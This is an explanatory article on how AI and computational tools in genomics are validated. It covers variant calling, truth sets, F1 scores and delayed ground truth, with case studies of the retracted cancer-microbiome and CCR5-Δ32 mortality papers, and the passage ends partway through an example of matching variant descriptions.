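# Validating AI tools in genomics research when errors surface years later

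## What do AI tools do in genomics, and why do their errors stay hidden?

Genomics is the study of genomes, the full DNA of a person or other organism. DNA is a long chain of four chemical bases, written A, C, G and T, and the human genome has about 3.1 billion of them. Laboratories now sequence hundreds of thousands of people. That is too much data to read by eye, so software lists the places where a person's DNA is unusual, estimates which of them matter for health, and predicts what the affected proteins look like and do. Over the past decade, machine-learning models have taken over much of this work. Validating these models means finding out whether their outputs are correct, but for most outputs the correct answer won't be known for years, if ever.

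### From a blood sample to a protein

A sequencing machine cannot read a chromosome from end to end. It produces many millions of overlapping fragments, called reads, which in the most common machines are at most a few hundred letters long. Nanopore sequencing gives much longer reads. A DNA strand passes through a tiny pore while the machine records changes in electric current, and a neural network converts that current into letters, a step called basecalling. *SqueezeCall*, a 2025 paper on one basecaller, explains that the conversion is hard because the pore holds several letters at once (five, in one pore version), so the current at any moment reflects the whole group. One such network, described in *Trade-offs in model compression for sequencing data-carrying DNA*, has three convolutional layers, which pick up local patterns in the signal, five LSTM layers, which carry information along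 the strand, and about 27.8 million adjustable parameters. According to the review *Oxford Nanopore Sequencing, a Promising Technology for Precision Diagnostics*, current pores and software get more than 99% of letters right. At that accuracy, a read of 10,000 letters can still contain dozens of mistakes.

The next step is alignment, which finds the position of each read on the reference genome, the standard human DNA sequence that laboratories compare a person's data against (the version in general use is GRCh38). Conventional search algorithms do most of this, without a learned model. Where a stretch of DNA exists in several near-identical copies, a read can be matched to the wrong copy.

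Once about 30 aligned reads cover a typical position, the pipeline reaches variant calling. A variant is a place where the person's DNA differs from the reference genome, and a variant caller is software that uses the reads to identify which variants the sample carries. The best-known AI caller, Google's DeepVariant, arranges the reads around a candidate position into something like an image and passes it to a convolutional neural network, a kind of model developed for recognising pictures. Google Research's *DeepVariant* announcement describes a training set of tens of millions of examples, all made from genomes whose sequence was already well established. Other callers use less AI. DNAscope, for example, combines a conventional statistical caller with a machine-learning model that determines the genotype, meaning whether the variant is on one or both of the person's two copies (Abdelwahab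 and Torkamaneh, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in variant calling*). Both kinds of caller produce a text file with one line per variant.

*The average individual genome* (Wright, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) found 4.3 to 5.3 million variants in a typical person, using sequences from nearly 900,000 adults in two research collections, UK Biobank and the American programme All of Us. Almost all of these variants are common and harmless.

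Researchers sort through a person's variants by annotation, which means attaching a meaning to a variant, gene or protein. Wright and colleagues first ran a program from the Ensembl genome project that works out where each variant falls in relation to known genes. They then added scores from variant effect predictors, models that estimate how likely a variant is to damage a protein or cause disease. One of these, REVEL, combines the scores of older predictors into a single number between 0 and 1. Another, SpliceAI, is a deep neural network that uses the surrounding DNA to estimate whether a variant disturbs splicing, the cutting and joining of a gene's RNA copy before the cell makes protein from it. Finally, they looked up the variants in ClinVar, the public archive in which laboratories record whether they judge a variant pathogenic (disease-causing), benign or uncertain. The median person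 had 9,600 variants that swap one amino acid in a protein for another, and 28 of these had a REVEL score above 0.7, high enough to raise suspicion. In genes with an established link to disease, the average person also had one to three rare variants that ClinVar lists as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, and about 50 rare variants of uncertain significance, which have too little evidence either way.

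Protein analysis starts from the chain of amino acids that a gene encodes. AlphaFold2, a deep-learning model from Google DeepMind, predicts a three-dimensional structure from this chain and gives a confidence score for every amino acid. The score is also a prediction. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains that part of the network learned during training to estimate how closely its structures would match ones from crystallography, and that it makes the same estimate for proteins that no one has crystallised. Other models predict a protein's function, which they describe with terms from a standard vocabulary such as the Gene Ontology or, for enzymes, with a four-part code that identifies the reaction. Many of these function models build on protein language models, networks that learn regularities from millions of protein sequences much as a chatbot's network learns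 from text.

### Precision, recall and F1

Testers need a truth set to score any of these tools. This is a list of variants or a whole genome sequence that is established well enough to serve as a reference. They count errors only inside the benchmark region, the part of the genome where the truth set is reliable.

A clinical laboratory's test of its own tumour-sequencing pipeline, which *Decentralizing Clinical Tumor Exome Analysis* reports, gives a compact example. The truth set listed 475 single-letter mutations in a cancer cell line. The pipeline found 423 of them, missed 52, and reported 1,370 variants that were not on the list. Recall is the share of true items that the tool reports, here 423 out of 475, or 89%. Precision is the share of reported items that are true, here 423 out of 1,793, or 24%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

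F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This comes to about 0.37, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.56. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two figures, so good recall cannot make up for many false reports.

A score depends on the truth set as well as the tool, which partly explains the 24%. The laboratory ran the tumour sample without healthy tissue from the same donor, so its results included variants that the donor had inherited. The truth set listed only mutations that arose in the tumour, so inherited variants counted as false positives even when they were really in the DNA. When the laboratory tested its inherited-variant caller against a truth set of inherited variants, F1 was 0.9963.

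### How long the true answer takes

Researchers know the correct variant calls for a handful of people. The Genome in a Bottle consortium, hosted by the US standards institute NIST, has characterised seven human genomes: a pilot sample and two families of father, mother and son, one of Ashkenazi Jewish and one of Han Chinese ancestry. The consortium combined data from several sequencing technologies to build a truth set and a benchmark region for each genome. Any laboratory can buy DNA from these seven people, run its pipeline on it and count the errors the same week.

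Disease labels are slow to change. Under the professional guidelines, a variant counts as likely pathogenic or likely benign only at 90% confidence or more, so "uncertain" covers any probability of being pathogenic from 10% to 90%. A variant leaves that range when new evidence turns up, such as more patients, a family study or a laboratory experiment, and somebody reviews it again, which often doesn't happen. *Distinct rates of VUS reclassification are observed when subclassifying VUS* (Bennett, Karbassi and colleagues, 2024) followed 151,368 variants at four clinical laboratories over several years, and 96.7% kept their original classification. That figure mostly reflects how rarely anyone checks, so it isn't good evidence that the first labels were right. At the two laboratories that logged every review, staff had evaluated the vast majority of variants only once. Among those they evaluated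 at least twice, 12% changed classification at one laboratory and 25% at the other. These rates shouldn't be applied to the remaining variants, because laboratories probably do not choose variants for a second look at random.

Establishing a protein's function involves a longer chain of delays. Connecting an unknown protein to its function "usually takes years", according to *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Someone has to pick the protein, produce it and test it. A reaction in a test tube is not conclusive, because an enzyme can carry out a reaction there that is not its function in the living cell. The result then has to be published in a journal and recorded by a biocurator, a specialist who enters findings from papers into databases. Curation is also a bottleneck, and some proteins remain "unknown"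 in the databases even though their function has been published.

The CAFA challenge, a recurring test of protein function prediction, scores predictions against experimental results that arrive after teams have submitted them. *On the state of protein function prediction* (Ramola, De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues, 2026) reports on the fourth round, which waited five years and covered 46,205 proteins. A shorter wait yields fewer proteins to score. *LAFA* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuous version of the test, which used 7,401 proteins that had gained experimental annotations between the database releases of September 2025 and March 2026. By comparison, the reviewed part of UniProt, the main protein database, has about 550,000 entries. *LAFA* also points out that a correct prediction counts as wrong if nobody has confirmed it by the closing date. This is a problem with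 delayed ground truth, a true answer that becomes available only after a prediction has been made and used.

Most predictions are never tested in a laboratory, and at current rates laboratories will not catch up. *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome* (Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder, 2026) reports that UniProt held about 200 million protein entries in January 2026 and was due to keep 141 million after a large pruning. Computers annotated nearly all of them. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues cite estimates ranging from under 0.5% to 15% for the share of proteins with any link to experimental data.

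Errors in variant calling can also stay hidden in everyday use. A caller may do very well on the seven benchmark genomes, but a patient's genome has no truth set, and no one will ever fully check the patient's five million variants.

### Why wrong outputs pass for right ones

A false variant appears in the results file in the same format as a true one. A wrong enzyme prediction comes with a valid code and the name of a real enzyme. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues had to compare 453 enzyme predictions with the literature by hand to find the 245 that conflicted with existing evidence.

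Few users do anything like that, because the next program in the pipeline needs the output and takes it as data. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Genomic Data Analysis* makes this point about variant calls, on which disease interpretation, risk scores and treatment choices all depend. Researchers also feed AlphaFold protein structures into programs that predict whether a variant damages a protein, and those structures can go out of date. Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues (2025), in *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database*, found that 631 of 20,504 human structures in the public AlphaFold collection conflicted with the protein sequences in UniProt's June 2025 release. AlphaFold may have modelled those 631 well from the 2021 sequences, but a user who downloads one has no reason to suspect that the sequence has since changed.

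Annotations spread in a similar way. Most protein functions in UniProt are inferred from similarity. If a new protein resembles a known one, software copies the label across. But related proteins often have different functions, and de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues cite work in which this copying mislabelled up to 80% of the members of a protein family and such errors increased over time. Developers then draw training data for the next model from the database that contains these wrong labels.

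Checking predictions also attracts little attention. In *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored*, the data scientist Thomas (2025) compared the paper that published the enzyme predictions with the audit that found serious errors in them. The original had 22,000 views and ranked in the top 5% of research outputs for online attention. The audit, then a preprint, had received a small fraction of that attention. One pair of papers is thin evidence, and the audit was newer. The audit also depended on luck, since most predictions have no reader who has already studied the protein. Its lead author had studied one of the proteins more than a decade earlier and knew from her own experiments that the prediction was wrong.

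### Random and systematic error

Collecting more data reduces random error but makes bias harder to suspect. Any measurement can be treated as the true value plus a fixed bias plus random noise. Averaging *n* independent measurements shrinks the noise in proportion to 1/√*n*, so four times the data halves it. The bias doesn't change, so the margin of error narrows around the wrong value.

If a sequencer misreads one letter in a hundred at random, and 30 reads cover a position, the chance that at least half of them are wrong is less than one in a billion trillion, so the caller can safely ignore the stray letters. Random errors that do get through also leave a trace. In human DNA, swaps between A and G or between C and T are about twice as common as all other single-letter swaps together. Errors that fall equally on both groups lower this ratio, as *Short-read aligner performance in germline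 variant identification* notes, and an analyst can notice the drop without a truth set.

Systematic errors repeat across samples and laboratories. For example, GRCh38 contains some false duplications, stretches that appear twice in the reference genome but only once in real genomes. Reads from the one real copy can scatter over two locations, and the caller then misses variants there in every sample that any laboratory aligns to that reference. NIST now distributes a version that masks the duplicates. Greater sequencing depth may not remove systematic errors. In the figures that Abdelwahab and Torkamaneh collected, DeepVariant's F1 for small insertions and deletions was 99.6% on standard short reads at 30-fold coverage but 76.8% on nanopore reads at 90-fold, which suggests that the nanopore reads tended to be wrong in the same places. Models can also add their own bias. De Crécy-Lagard and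 colleagues suspect that where a protein's sequence gives no usable signal, a function predictor's output drifts towards the most common labels in its training data.

Large studies can agree and still be wrong, because methods that share components can make correlated errors, meaning mistakes at the same places. Wright and colleagues found that people of African ancestry had roughly one to three million more missing calls than other groups, possibly because their reads fit poorly to a reference genome that comes mostly from people of European-like ancestry. The results matched closely across the British and American collections. Both collections had used short-read sequencing, the same reference genome and the same version of the same variant caller, and Wright and colleagues attribute the match partly to this similar technology. Systematic errors also led to the claim, published in 2020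 and retracted in 2024, that each type of cancer has its own signature of microbes.

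## Which wrong results lasted, and what exposed them?

The claim about cancer microbes came from Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020), in *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*. They used The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American collection of DNA and RNA sequences from tumours, healthy tissue and blood. The Atlas is meant for studying human genes, but any bacteria or viruses in a tumour should leave some of their DNA among the sequences. Poore and colleagues searched about 18,000 samples for microbial sequences and trained machine-learning models on the counts. For 32 of 33 cancer types, a model could tell that cancer from all the others, usually with an accuracy of 95% to 100%. Some models worked on blood samples, which raised hopes of a blood test for cancer. By mid-2024 the paper had 610 citations, according to Retraction Watch, a site that tracks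 withdrawn research, and it had helped to launch a start-up, Micronoma.

The microbes the models relied on were an early reason for doubt. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer (2023), in *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure*, looked up the top microbe for each cancer. For adrenal cancer it was Hepandensovirus, which infects crustaceans. For bladder cancer it was a bacterium from seaweed, for cervical cancer a grapevine virus, and for an eye cancer a bacterium that sickens coral.

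They also objected to accuracy as a measure. Only 79 of the 18,116 samples came from patients with adrenal cancer, so a program that always answered "some other cancer" would be right 99.6% of the time. On the data with the strictest removal of suspected contaminants, only five of the 33 models did significantly better than a constant answer. The adrenal model was one of the five, so something in the data did separate adrenal cancers from the rest, but that signal was very unlikely to come from a shrimp virus.

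### Human DNA counted as bacteria

Poore and colleagues started with the reads that did not align to the human reference genome, assuming that most of them were not human. They ran these through Kraken, a program that assigns a read to a microbe if the two share an exact match of at least 31 letters. Their database held 59,974 microbial genomes and no human genome.

In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023), Gihawi, Ge and colleagues tested the assumption that the unaligned reads were non-human, using 1,255 samples from three cancers. The team included the Johns Hopkins laboratory that developed Kraken. They aligned those reads to CHM13, a complete human genome published in 2022. Depending on the cancer, 14.5% to 51% of the reads matched human DNA, an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million reads per sample.

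Most of these reads would have matched nothing in a clean microbial database. But many bacterial genomes in public archives are drafts, assembled only into fragments, and some of the fragments are human DNA mislabeled as bacterial, a problem called database contamination. When a human read matches one of these fragments, Kraken counts the read as bacterial.

Gihawi, Ge and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a single bladder tumour, for which the 2020 data listed 327,985 reads of *Streptococcus*. Using a database of complete genomes, they found only one. To imitate the original set-up, they then built a database from all 10,270 *Streptococcus* genomes that were public in 2016, including drafts, and left out the human genome. Kraken assigned 1.4 million pairs of reads to *Streptococcus*, and 98.1% of those reads aligned to human DNA. When they added the human genome to the same database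 and changed nothing else, the count fell to 10,792.

The problem affected nearly the whole table of counts. Among the bladder cancer entries with at least ten reads, 98.5% were at least ten times too high, and 0.2% came within 50% of the recount.

### How a count of zero became a signal

Misassigned human reads don't explain the Hepandensovirus result, because only one of the 17,625 samples had any reads of that virus, and that sample had just two.

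The virus became useful to the model during normalisation, a step that puts samples from different sources on a common scale. Several sequencing centres had contributed to the Atlas, and each left technical traces in the data, known as batch effects. Poore and colleagues therefore converted the counts to a logarithmic scale and adjusted them for technical variables such as the centre. Afterwards, 71 of the 79 adrenal samples had exactly the same Hepandensovirus value, 3.078874655, and only 77 of the other samples had a value that low. A model could therefore find most adrenal cancers with one cut-off on this value, even though none of them contained the virus.

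As a simplified example, suppose laboratory A sequences kidney tumours and laboratory B sequences lung tumours. Normalising a sample means adding 1 to every count (because zero has no logarithm), taking base-10 logarithms, and subtracting the sample's average.

| Sample | Laboratory | Reads of microbe X | Reads of microbe Y | Reads of microbe Z | Average of the logarithms | Z after normalisation |
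|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney 1 | A | 999 | 999 | 0 | (3 + 3 + 0) / 3 = 2 | −2 |
| Kidney 2 | A | 9,999 | 99 | 0 | (4 + 2 + 0) / 3 = 2 | −2 |
| Lung 1 | B | 99 | 9 | 0 | (2 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 1 | −1 |
| Lung 2 | B | 9 | 99 | 0 | (1 + 2 + 0) / 3 = 1 | −1 |

Microbe Z is absent from every sample, yet its normalised value separates the two cancers perfectly because it reflects how many reads of X and Y each sample had. If kidney tumours really do contain more microbes, the model is indirectly using a real difference between the cancers. But the model may be separating samples by laboratory, if laboratory A simply sequenced more deeply or left more human reads in its samples. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer pointed out that centre and cancer type were closely linked in the Atlas.

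Gihawi, Ge and colleagues measured how large this effect could be. They selected samples and microbes for which every raw count was zero, took the normalised values for these from the 2020 study, and ran the original modelling code on them. The resulting models had a median sensitivity of 94% (the share of samples of a given cancer that they recognised) and a median specificity of 90% (the share of other samples that they correctly rejected). Fourteen of the 32 models did at least as well as the published ones. They concluded that normalisation had added information about the cancer type to the data, though they could not say at which step.

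Austin and Korem (2025), in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*, dispute that conclusion. The toy calculation above is a version of their argument. It makes an empty column predictive without using cancer labels or information from other samples, so it cannot leak the answer. They applied a similar calculation to the four microbes that the critics had singled out and reproduced the association with cancer type for three of them. They also argue that the all-zero test contained information, because the normalised values summarised everything else in the sample. A better test is to shuffle the cancer labels before normalisation and then run the whole pipeline. This is a negative control, because a model trained on shuffled labels should do no better than chance. If it does, it must be getting the answer from a leak.

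Salzberg (2025), in *Reply to Austin and Korem*, called this a straw man and stood by the original findings, but he did not contest the theory. Austin and Korem seem to be right on the narrow point that a predictive empty column doesn't prove a leak, but this does little to support the 2020 result. If the other counts in a sample are mostly misassigned human reads, a summary of them is mostly a summary of human reads. Austin and Korem, who both co-wrote the 2024 defence of the study, left contamination out of their analysis and said they were not validating the original findings.

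### The defence and the retraction

Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024) made that defence in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, whose first author had also led the 2020 paper. They said the normalisation software had never received the cancer types. They also trained two sets of new models within single sequencing centres, where differences between centres cannot help, one on raw counts and the other on normalised counts. Both sets did about equally well and relied on similar microbes. This is decent evidence that normalisation did not create the whole result, but much weaker evidence that the models were detecting microbes, because the raw counts were full of human reads. Those reads could easily differ between cancers, since tumours gain, lose and mutate different parts of the genome.

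To check for contamination, they searched the original database and found human sequence in 583 of 59,963 genomes, just under 1%. After they deleted all 145 genera with an affected genome, the models performed about as well as before.

One per cent is weak reassurance, because a little human DNA in a microbial genome can produce many false matches. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* (Ge, Lu and colleagues, 2024) explains that most of the human fragments in microbial genomes are repeats, sequences that occur in very many copies across human DNA. A single stray repeat can therefore collect tens or even hundreds of thousands of reads from one tumour. The deletion of 145 genera is a more direct test, but the program that chose them missed a good deal of contamination. Sepich-Poore and colleagues built a more sensitive program for the same paper, and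 it found twice as many contaminated genomes in a second database from the 2020 study.

They had used that second database in 2020 to confirm the main result with a different alignment method. To show that this method was sound, they ran it on artificial reads generated from human DNA alone, and it classified only about 0.003% of them as microbial. But the head and neck cancer samples that the critics downloaded averaged about 775 million reads. At that rate, each sample would produce about 23,000 false microbial reads. In the critics' recount of bladder cancer, the 20 most abundant genera averaged between 10 and 447 reads each, so false reads on that scale could far outnumber the real ones.

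Sepich-Poore and colleagues also argued that nobody could have used CHM13 in 2020, because it did not exist. That is a fair defense against blame, but it doesn't affect whether the counts were right. Their estimate of the microbial share of all reads had already dropped from 2.5% in the 2020 paper to 0.08% in a 2022 paper that filtered with a newer human reference. Finally, they repeated the analysis with CHM13 and with the critics' pipeline, and still found differences between cancer types.

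*Nature* had experts review the criticism and the reply, and retracted the paper on June 26, 2024. According to the notice, which Retraction Watch reproduces, some findings were affected and "the corresponding conclusions are no longer supported". All the authors agreed to the retraction, but Rob Knight, who headed the group, maintained that the major conclusions were true, according to *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* in Becker's Hospital Review.

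More than a dozen other studies had built on the data by then. One of them, published in May 2022, used the normalised values to predict patients' survival and response to drugs. After the retraction, the team reran their analysis with an updated pipeline, could not reproduce their results, and withdrew the paper too (Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin, 2025, *Retraction Note*). Tracing the remaining dependent papers is slow, and some researchers still use the early data. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists recent examples.

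### What remains of the claim

Ge and colleagues, from the same Johns Hopkins laboratory, extended the recount to all 5,734 whole-genome samples in the Atlas, covering 25 cancer types. They filtered the reads against two human genomes and also kept a human genome in the database. They left out the Atlas's RNA data, which made up a large part of the 2020 study. The laboratories that prepared those samples had selected RNA molecules with a long tail of the letter A. Bacterial RNA lacks that tail, so any bacterial reads in these samples are almost certainly contamination.

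They could compare their counts with the 2020 ones for 4,550 samples. The older counts were too high by a median factor of 56, and the worst 5% were more than 9,000 times too high. *Science Translational Medicine* published the study in September 2025, and the cancer news site ecancer quotes Salzberg as finding no association between microbiomes and many types of cancer.

A very strict filter could also produce low counts by discarding real microbes, but this method still found a virus that was certain to be there. Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes most cervical cancers, and Ge and colleagues found more than 1,000 reads from at least one HPV strain in 50 of 64 cervical tumour samples. Of the 66 samples without tumour, one had that many reads of HPV-16, the main cancer-causing strain.

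Ge and colleagues also examined a 2022 study that linked fungi to cancer using many of the same samples. The study reported 656,503 reads of the fungus *Trichosporon asahii* in one lung sample. When Ge's team aligned that sample's reads to the fungal genome, 99.99% of the matches fell on a single stretch of 80 letters. Of those letters, 58 were identical to a synthetic sequence that laboratories use in sequencing. This reagent sequence had ended up in the fungus's published genome, so every sample with traces of the reagent appeared to contain the fungus.

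Ma and colleagues compared the newer data from the two sides. For 62% of the combinations of species and cancer type tested, the two data sets agreed significantly on which samples contained the microbe. For most cancers, the two profiles also resembled each other more than they resembled profiles of other cancers. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that the signatures are biological. That conclusion looks too strong, because both sides analysed the same sequencing data. If equipment at one centre contaminated its samples with a bacterium, both pipelines would find it there, and their errors would be correlated.

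Clinical tests on the same patients are a better standard. Results from both data sets agreed well with these tests for HPV, with F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.93, but poorly for *Helicobacter pylori* in stomach cancer and hepatitis B in liver cancer, two infections with a well-established role in those diseases. The near-perfect classifiers are therefore no longer supported, while the weaker claim that some cancers differ in their traces of microbes is still open.

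### A genotyping error in 409,693 people

Errors can survive peer review even when no contaminated database or machine-learning model is involved. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two babies whose CCR5 gene he had edited. He wanted to imitate CCR5-Δ32, a natural deletion of 32 DNA letters that protects people with two copies of it against HIV. Wei and Nielsen (2019), in *CCR5-∆32 is deleterious in the homozygous state in humans*, tested whether the deletion is also harmful. Using data on 409,693 people of British ancestry in UK Biobank, they reported in June 2019 that people with two copies had a 21% higher death rate.

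Most of UK Biobank's genetic data then came from arrays rather than sequencing. An array carries short probes that bind to chosen sites, and software infers from the signal strength whether a person has zero, one or two copies of a variant. Wei and Nielsen used a probe for a very rare single-letter variant inside the stretch that Δ32 removes. Because almost no living person has that variant, they reasoned that the probe must actually be detecting the deletion. Among other checks, they found that the probe's variant had a frequency of 11.6%, close to the known frequency of the deletion, and that its results correlated strongly with those of a neighbouring marker that people usually inherit together with Δ32.

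Their second line of evidence came from a standard check on genotype data. Everyone has two copies of the gene, one from each parent. If a share *p* of all copies in a population carries the deletion, and the copies combine at random, then the expected shares of people are:

two copies: *p*²  
one copy: 2*p*(1 − *p*)  
no copies: (1 − *p*)²

UK Biobank had fewer people with two copies of the deletion than the Hardy-Weinberg proportions predict. Volunteers joined at an average age of 56.5, so Wei and Nielsen took the shortage to mean that some people with two copies had died before they could enrol. They compared the deletion with 5,932 other variants of similar frequency, and only 20 showed a larger shortage. But a faulty probe can also produce a shortage, which is why geneticists routinely use departures from Hardy-Weinberg proportions to find bad genotype data. The comparison with other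 variants showed that the shortage was unusual, but not whether deaths or a faulty probe caused it.

The cause was the probe, which matched the normal sequence better than the sequence left by the deletion. Its signal was therefore weaker in carriers, and the software more often recorded no result for them. In *No statistical evidence for an effect of CCR5-∆32 on lifespan* (2019), Maier, Akbari and colleagues measured these missing results using newly released exome data, which come from sequencing the protein-coding parts of the genome. The array had no result for 17.3% of people with two copies of the deletion, 4.6% of those with one, and 2.9% of those with none.

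Those rates are enough to produce a false shortage. The table below starts from 100,000 people in exact Hardy-Weinberg proportions, with *p* = 0.1159.

| Copies of the deletion | People | Share with no array result | People the array records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1,343 | 17.3% | 1,111 |
| One | 20,493 | 4.6% | 19,550 |
| None | 78,163 | 2.9% | 75,896 |

Among the remaining 96,557 people, the deletion's frequency appears to be 11.3%, so the formula predicts that 1,227 people have two copies. The array records 1,111, which is 9% too few, even though nobody has died.

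A blog post by the epidemiologist Sean Harrison started the correction in June 2019. He reported that the result did not replicate at the neighbouring marker. Wei and Nielsen had passed over that marker because it had no result for 10.3% of participants, compared with a few per cent for the probe they chose. But nearly all of those gaps came from an older array, used for the first tenth of the volunteers, which did not include the marker. On the newer array it failed in only 0.08% of people. The important question was whether the missing results depended on genotype, which cannot be judged from the overall percentage.

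Maier and colleagues found no departure from Hardy-Weinberg proportions at the better marker, and no association with mortality. Wei and Nielsen had reported that this marker gave similar survival results, but had not shown the figures. *Nature Medicine* retracted their paper on October 8, 2019, according to Makowski's *Error in Study Linking HIV Resistance Gene to Increased Mortality*. Wei and Nielsen both co-authored the reanalysis with Maier.

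The probe explains the shortage of carriers but doesn't by itself explain the 21% increase in mortality. Losing some carriers from the data makes the group smaller, but there is no obvious reason it would raise the death rate among the rest. The mortality estimate was also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 43%. Maier and colleagues found no evidence of an effect, but they calculate that the data had only a 75% chance of revealing a true 20% increase, so they can't exclude one.

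This genotyping error did not involve an AI model, but it is relevant because AI tools take the same kind of data as input. A model trained on these genotypes would have learned from the same gaps.

### How long the errors lasted

The mortality claim lasted four months and the microbial signatures more than four years, partly because the signatures took more work to check. Harrison needed only a second marker from the same database, whereas recounting the microbes meant downloading and reprocessing the reads of more than a thousand samples.

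Cases like these can't be used to estimate an error rate, because they include only failures that somebody discovered, in prominent papers whose data other researchers could obtain. Researchers might never recheck an obscure result with the same flaw, and nobody knows how many such results exist.

| Result | Published | Retracted | Cause | Check that exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher mortality with two copies of CCR5-Δ32 (Wei and Nielsen) | June 2019 | October 8, 2019 | A probe that failed more often in carriers of the deletion | Comparison with a neighbouring marker, then with exome sequences from the same people |
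| Microbial signatures of 32 cancer types (Poore and colleagues) | March 11, 2020 | June 26, 2024 | Human reads counted as microbes, and normalisation that made empty counts predictive | A recount with the human genome in the database, and a comparison of counts before and after normalisation |
| Survival and drug response predicted from tumour microbes (Hermida and colleagues) | May 24, 2022 | 2025 | Input data from the 2020 microbe study | The authors' own rerun with an updated pipeline |

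## How is a variant caller tested against a known genome?

Unlike the researchers who exposed those errors, developers of variant callers have an answer key for seven people, whose genomes the Genome in a Bottle consortium has characterised. They use it to train their software as well as to test it, so knowing how a caller was trained makes its score easier to judge.

### How DeepVariant makes a call

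Google's DeepVariant starts from reads that other software has aligned to the reference genome. *Creating a universal SNP and small indel variant caller* (Poplin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes the original version, which works in three steps.

The program first searches for candidate variants. It goes through the reference genome one position at a time and counts the letters, insertions and deletions in the overlapping reads. Any difference from the reference becomes a candidate if it appears in enough reads and in a large enough share of them. The thresholds are deliberately low because later steps can reject a false candidate but can't recover a real variant that the search missed. This lets through many false candidates. In short reads from an Illumina machine at 31-fold coverage, about 5% of the candidates were false. In the error-prone long reads that PacBio machines produced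 at the time, 78% were false.

The second step turns each candidate into an image, 221 pixels wide and 100 high. Each column is a position in the genome, with the candidate in the middle. The top five rows contain the reference sequence, and each row below them contains one read. Red encodes the letter (250 for A, 180 for G, 100 for T and 30 for C), green encodes how reliable the letter and the read's alignment are, and blue encodes which DNA strand the read came from. Where a read matches the reference, the program dims the pixel to a fifth of its brightness so that differences stand out. Later versions replace the colours with separate layers of numbers. *Improving variant calling using population data and deep learning* lists six layers, including one for whether the read supports the candidate.

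If a person has a variant on one of their two copies of a chromosome, about half the rows should contain it. A random misreading usually affects only a row or two and often has a low quality score.

In the third step, a convolutional neural network classifies the image. It outputs three probabilities, which add up to 1, for the person having the variant on neither copy, on one copy, or on both. If these are 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, DeepVariant reports the variant as present on one copy. If the first is the largest, it reports no variant.

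Poplin and colleagues trained the network on people from Genome in a Bottle, whose genotypes were already known. They ran the first two steps on these people's reads, labelled each image with the true genotype, and gradually adjusted the network's parameters to make that genotype more probable. They wrote no rules about genetics or sequencing machines into the network, and usually started from one that had learned to classify ordinary photographs.

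To try the method on different sequencing machines, they trained the network on chromosomes 1 to 19 and tested it on 20 to 22. The network cut the share of false calls from 5% to 0.02% for the Illumina reads and from 78% to under 3% for the PacBio reads. It also threw out some real variants, which lowered recall on the PacBio data from 93.4% to 88.5%.

Because DeepVariant's network receives all the reads together in one image, it can learn which errors tend to occur together. GATK, a widely used statistical caller, treats errors in different reads as independent, which geneticists have long known to be untrue. DeepVariant's probabilities also matched the observed error rates much better than GATK's did.

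The weakness of this approach is that the training labels and the test answers come from the same consortium. Testing on a chromosome or person left out of training shows that the network has not simply memorised the answers. But if the truth sets contain the same kind of mistake throughout, the network will learn to make it, and the test will count it as correct.

### How Genome in a Bottle built its truth sets

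When the consortium began, no sequencing method was accurate enough to serve as the standard for the others (Zook 2013, *Integrating sequencing datasets to form highly confident SNP and indel genotype calls*). The team therefore combined many imperfect methods, reasoning that different methods should fail in different places. Zook, Chapman and colleagues (2014, *Integrating human sequence data sets*) built the first truth set, for the pilot genome HG001, using 14 data sets from five sequencing technologies, seven alignment programs and three variant callers. They arbitrated between the data sets where the results conflicted, and if they could not reach a confident call, they marked the region as uncertain and recorded why.

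That procedure produces two files for each genome, one listing the variants and the other listing the stretches of DNA that make up the benchmark region. Within that region, any position without a listed variant is counted as matching the reference genome, so any variant called there is an error.

Some of the listed variants fall outside the benchmark region, so they are not scored. *NanoCaller for accurate detection of SNPs and indels in difficult-to-map regions* gives counts for HG002, the son in the Ashkenazi Jewish family and the most heavily used benchmark genome. The current HG002 truth set lists about 3.46 million single-letter variants on chromosomes 1 to 22, and 2.7% of them lie outside the benchmark region. The share is 10.6% for small insertions and deletions (indels). Indels are harder to call, so the exclusions remove relatively more of the difficult cases.

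The benchmark region has grown as sequencing technology has improved. Version 3.2 relied mainly on short reads and covered 85% of HG002's genome. Version 4.2 covered 92% (Olson, Wagner and colleagues, 2022, *PrecisionFDA Truth Challenge V2*). The consortium added PacBio's HiFi reads, which are long reads much more accurate than its earlier ones, and linked reads, which are short reads tagged to show which ones came from the same long molecule. These let the consortium include genes that are hard to align, such as PMS2. For the major histocompatibility complex (MHC), a stretch of about five million letters with many immune genes that differ greatly between people, the consortium assembled HG002's own sequence from the reads. NIST now distributes version 4.2.1 for all seven genomes.

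*Pangenome-aware DeepVariant* (Asri, Chang and colleagues, 2025) notes that this version still depends heavily on Illumina data where a letter or short pattern repeats many times in a row. In these repeats, the test may therefore count an Illumina error as correct and mark a correct call made from other reads as wrong. Later truth sets cover more of the genome by using a large family or a complete assembly of HG002.

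### Matching and counting the calls

Comparing a caller's output with the truth set sounds like a matter of matching two lists line by line. But one variant can have several correct descriptions. Suppose that the reference genome and the person's DNA read as follows:

Reference: T CA CA CA G  
Person: T CA CA G

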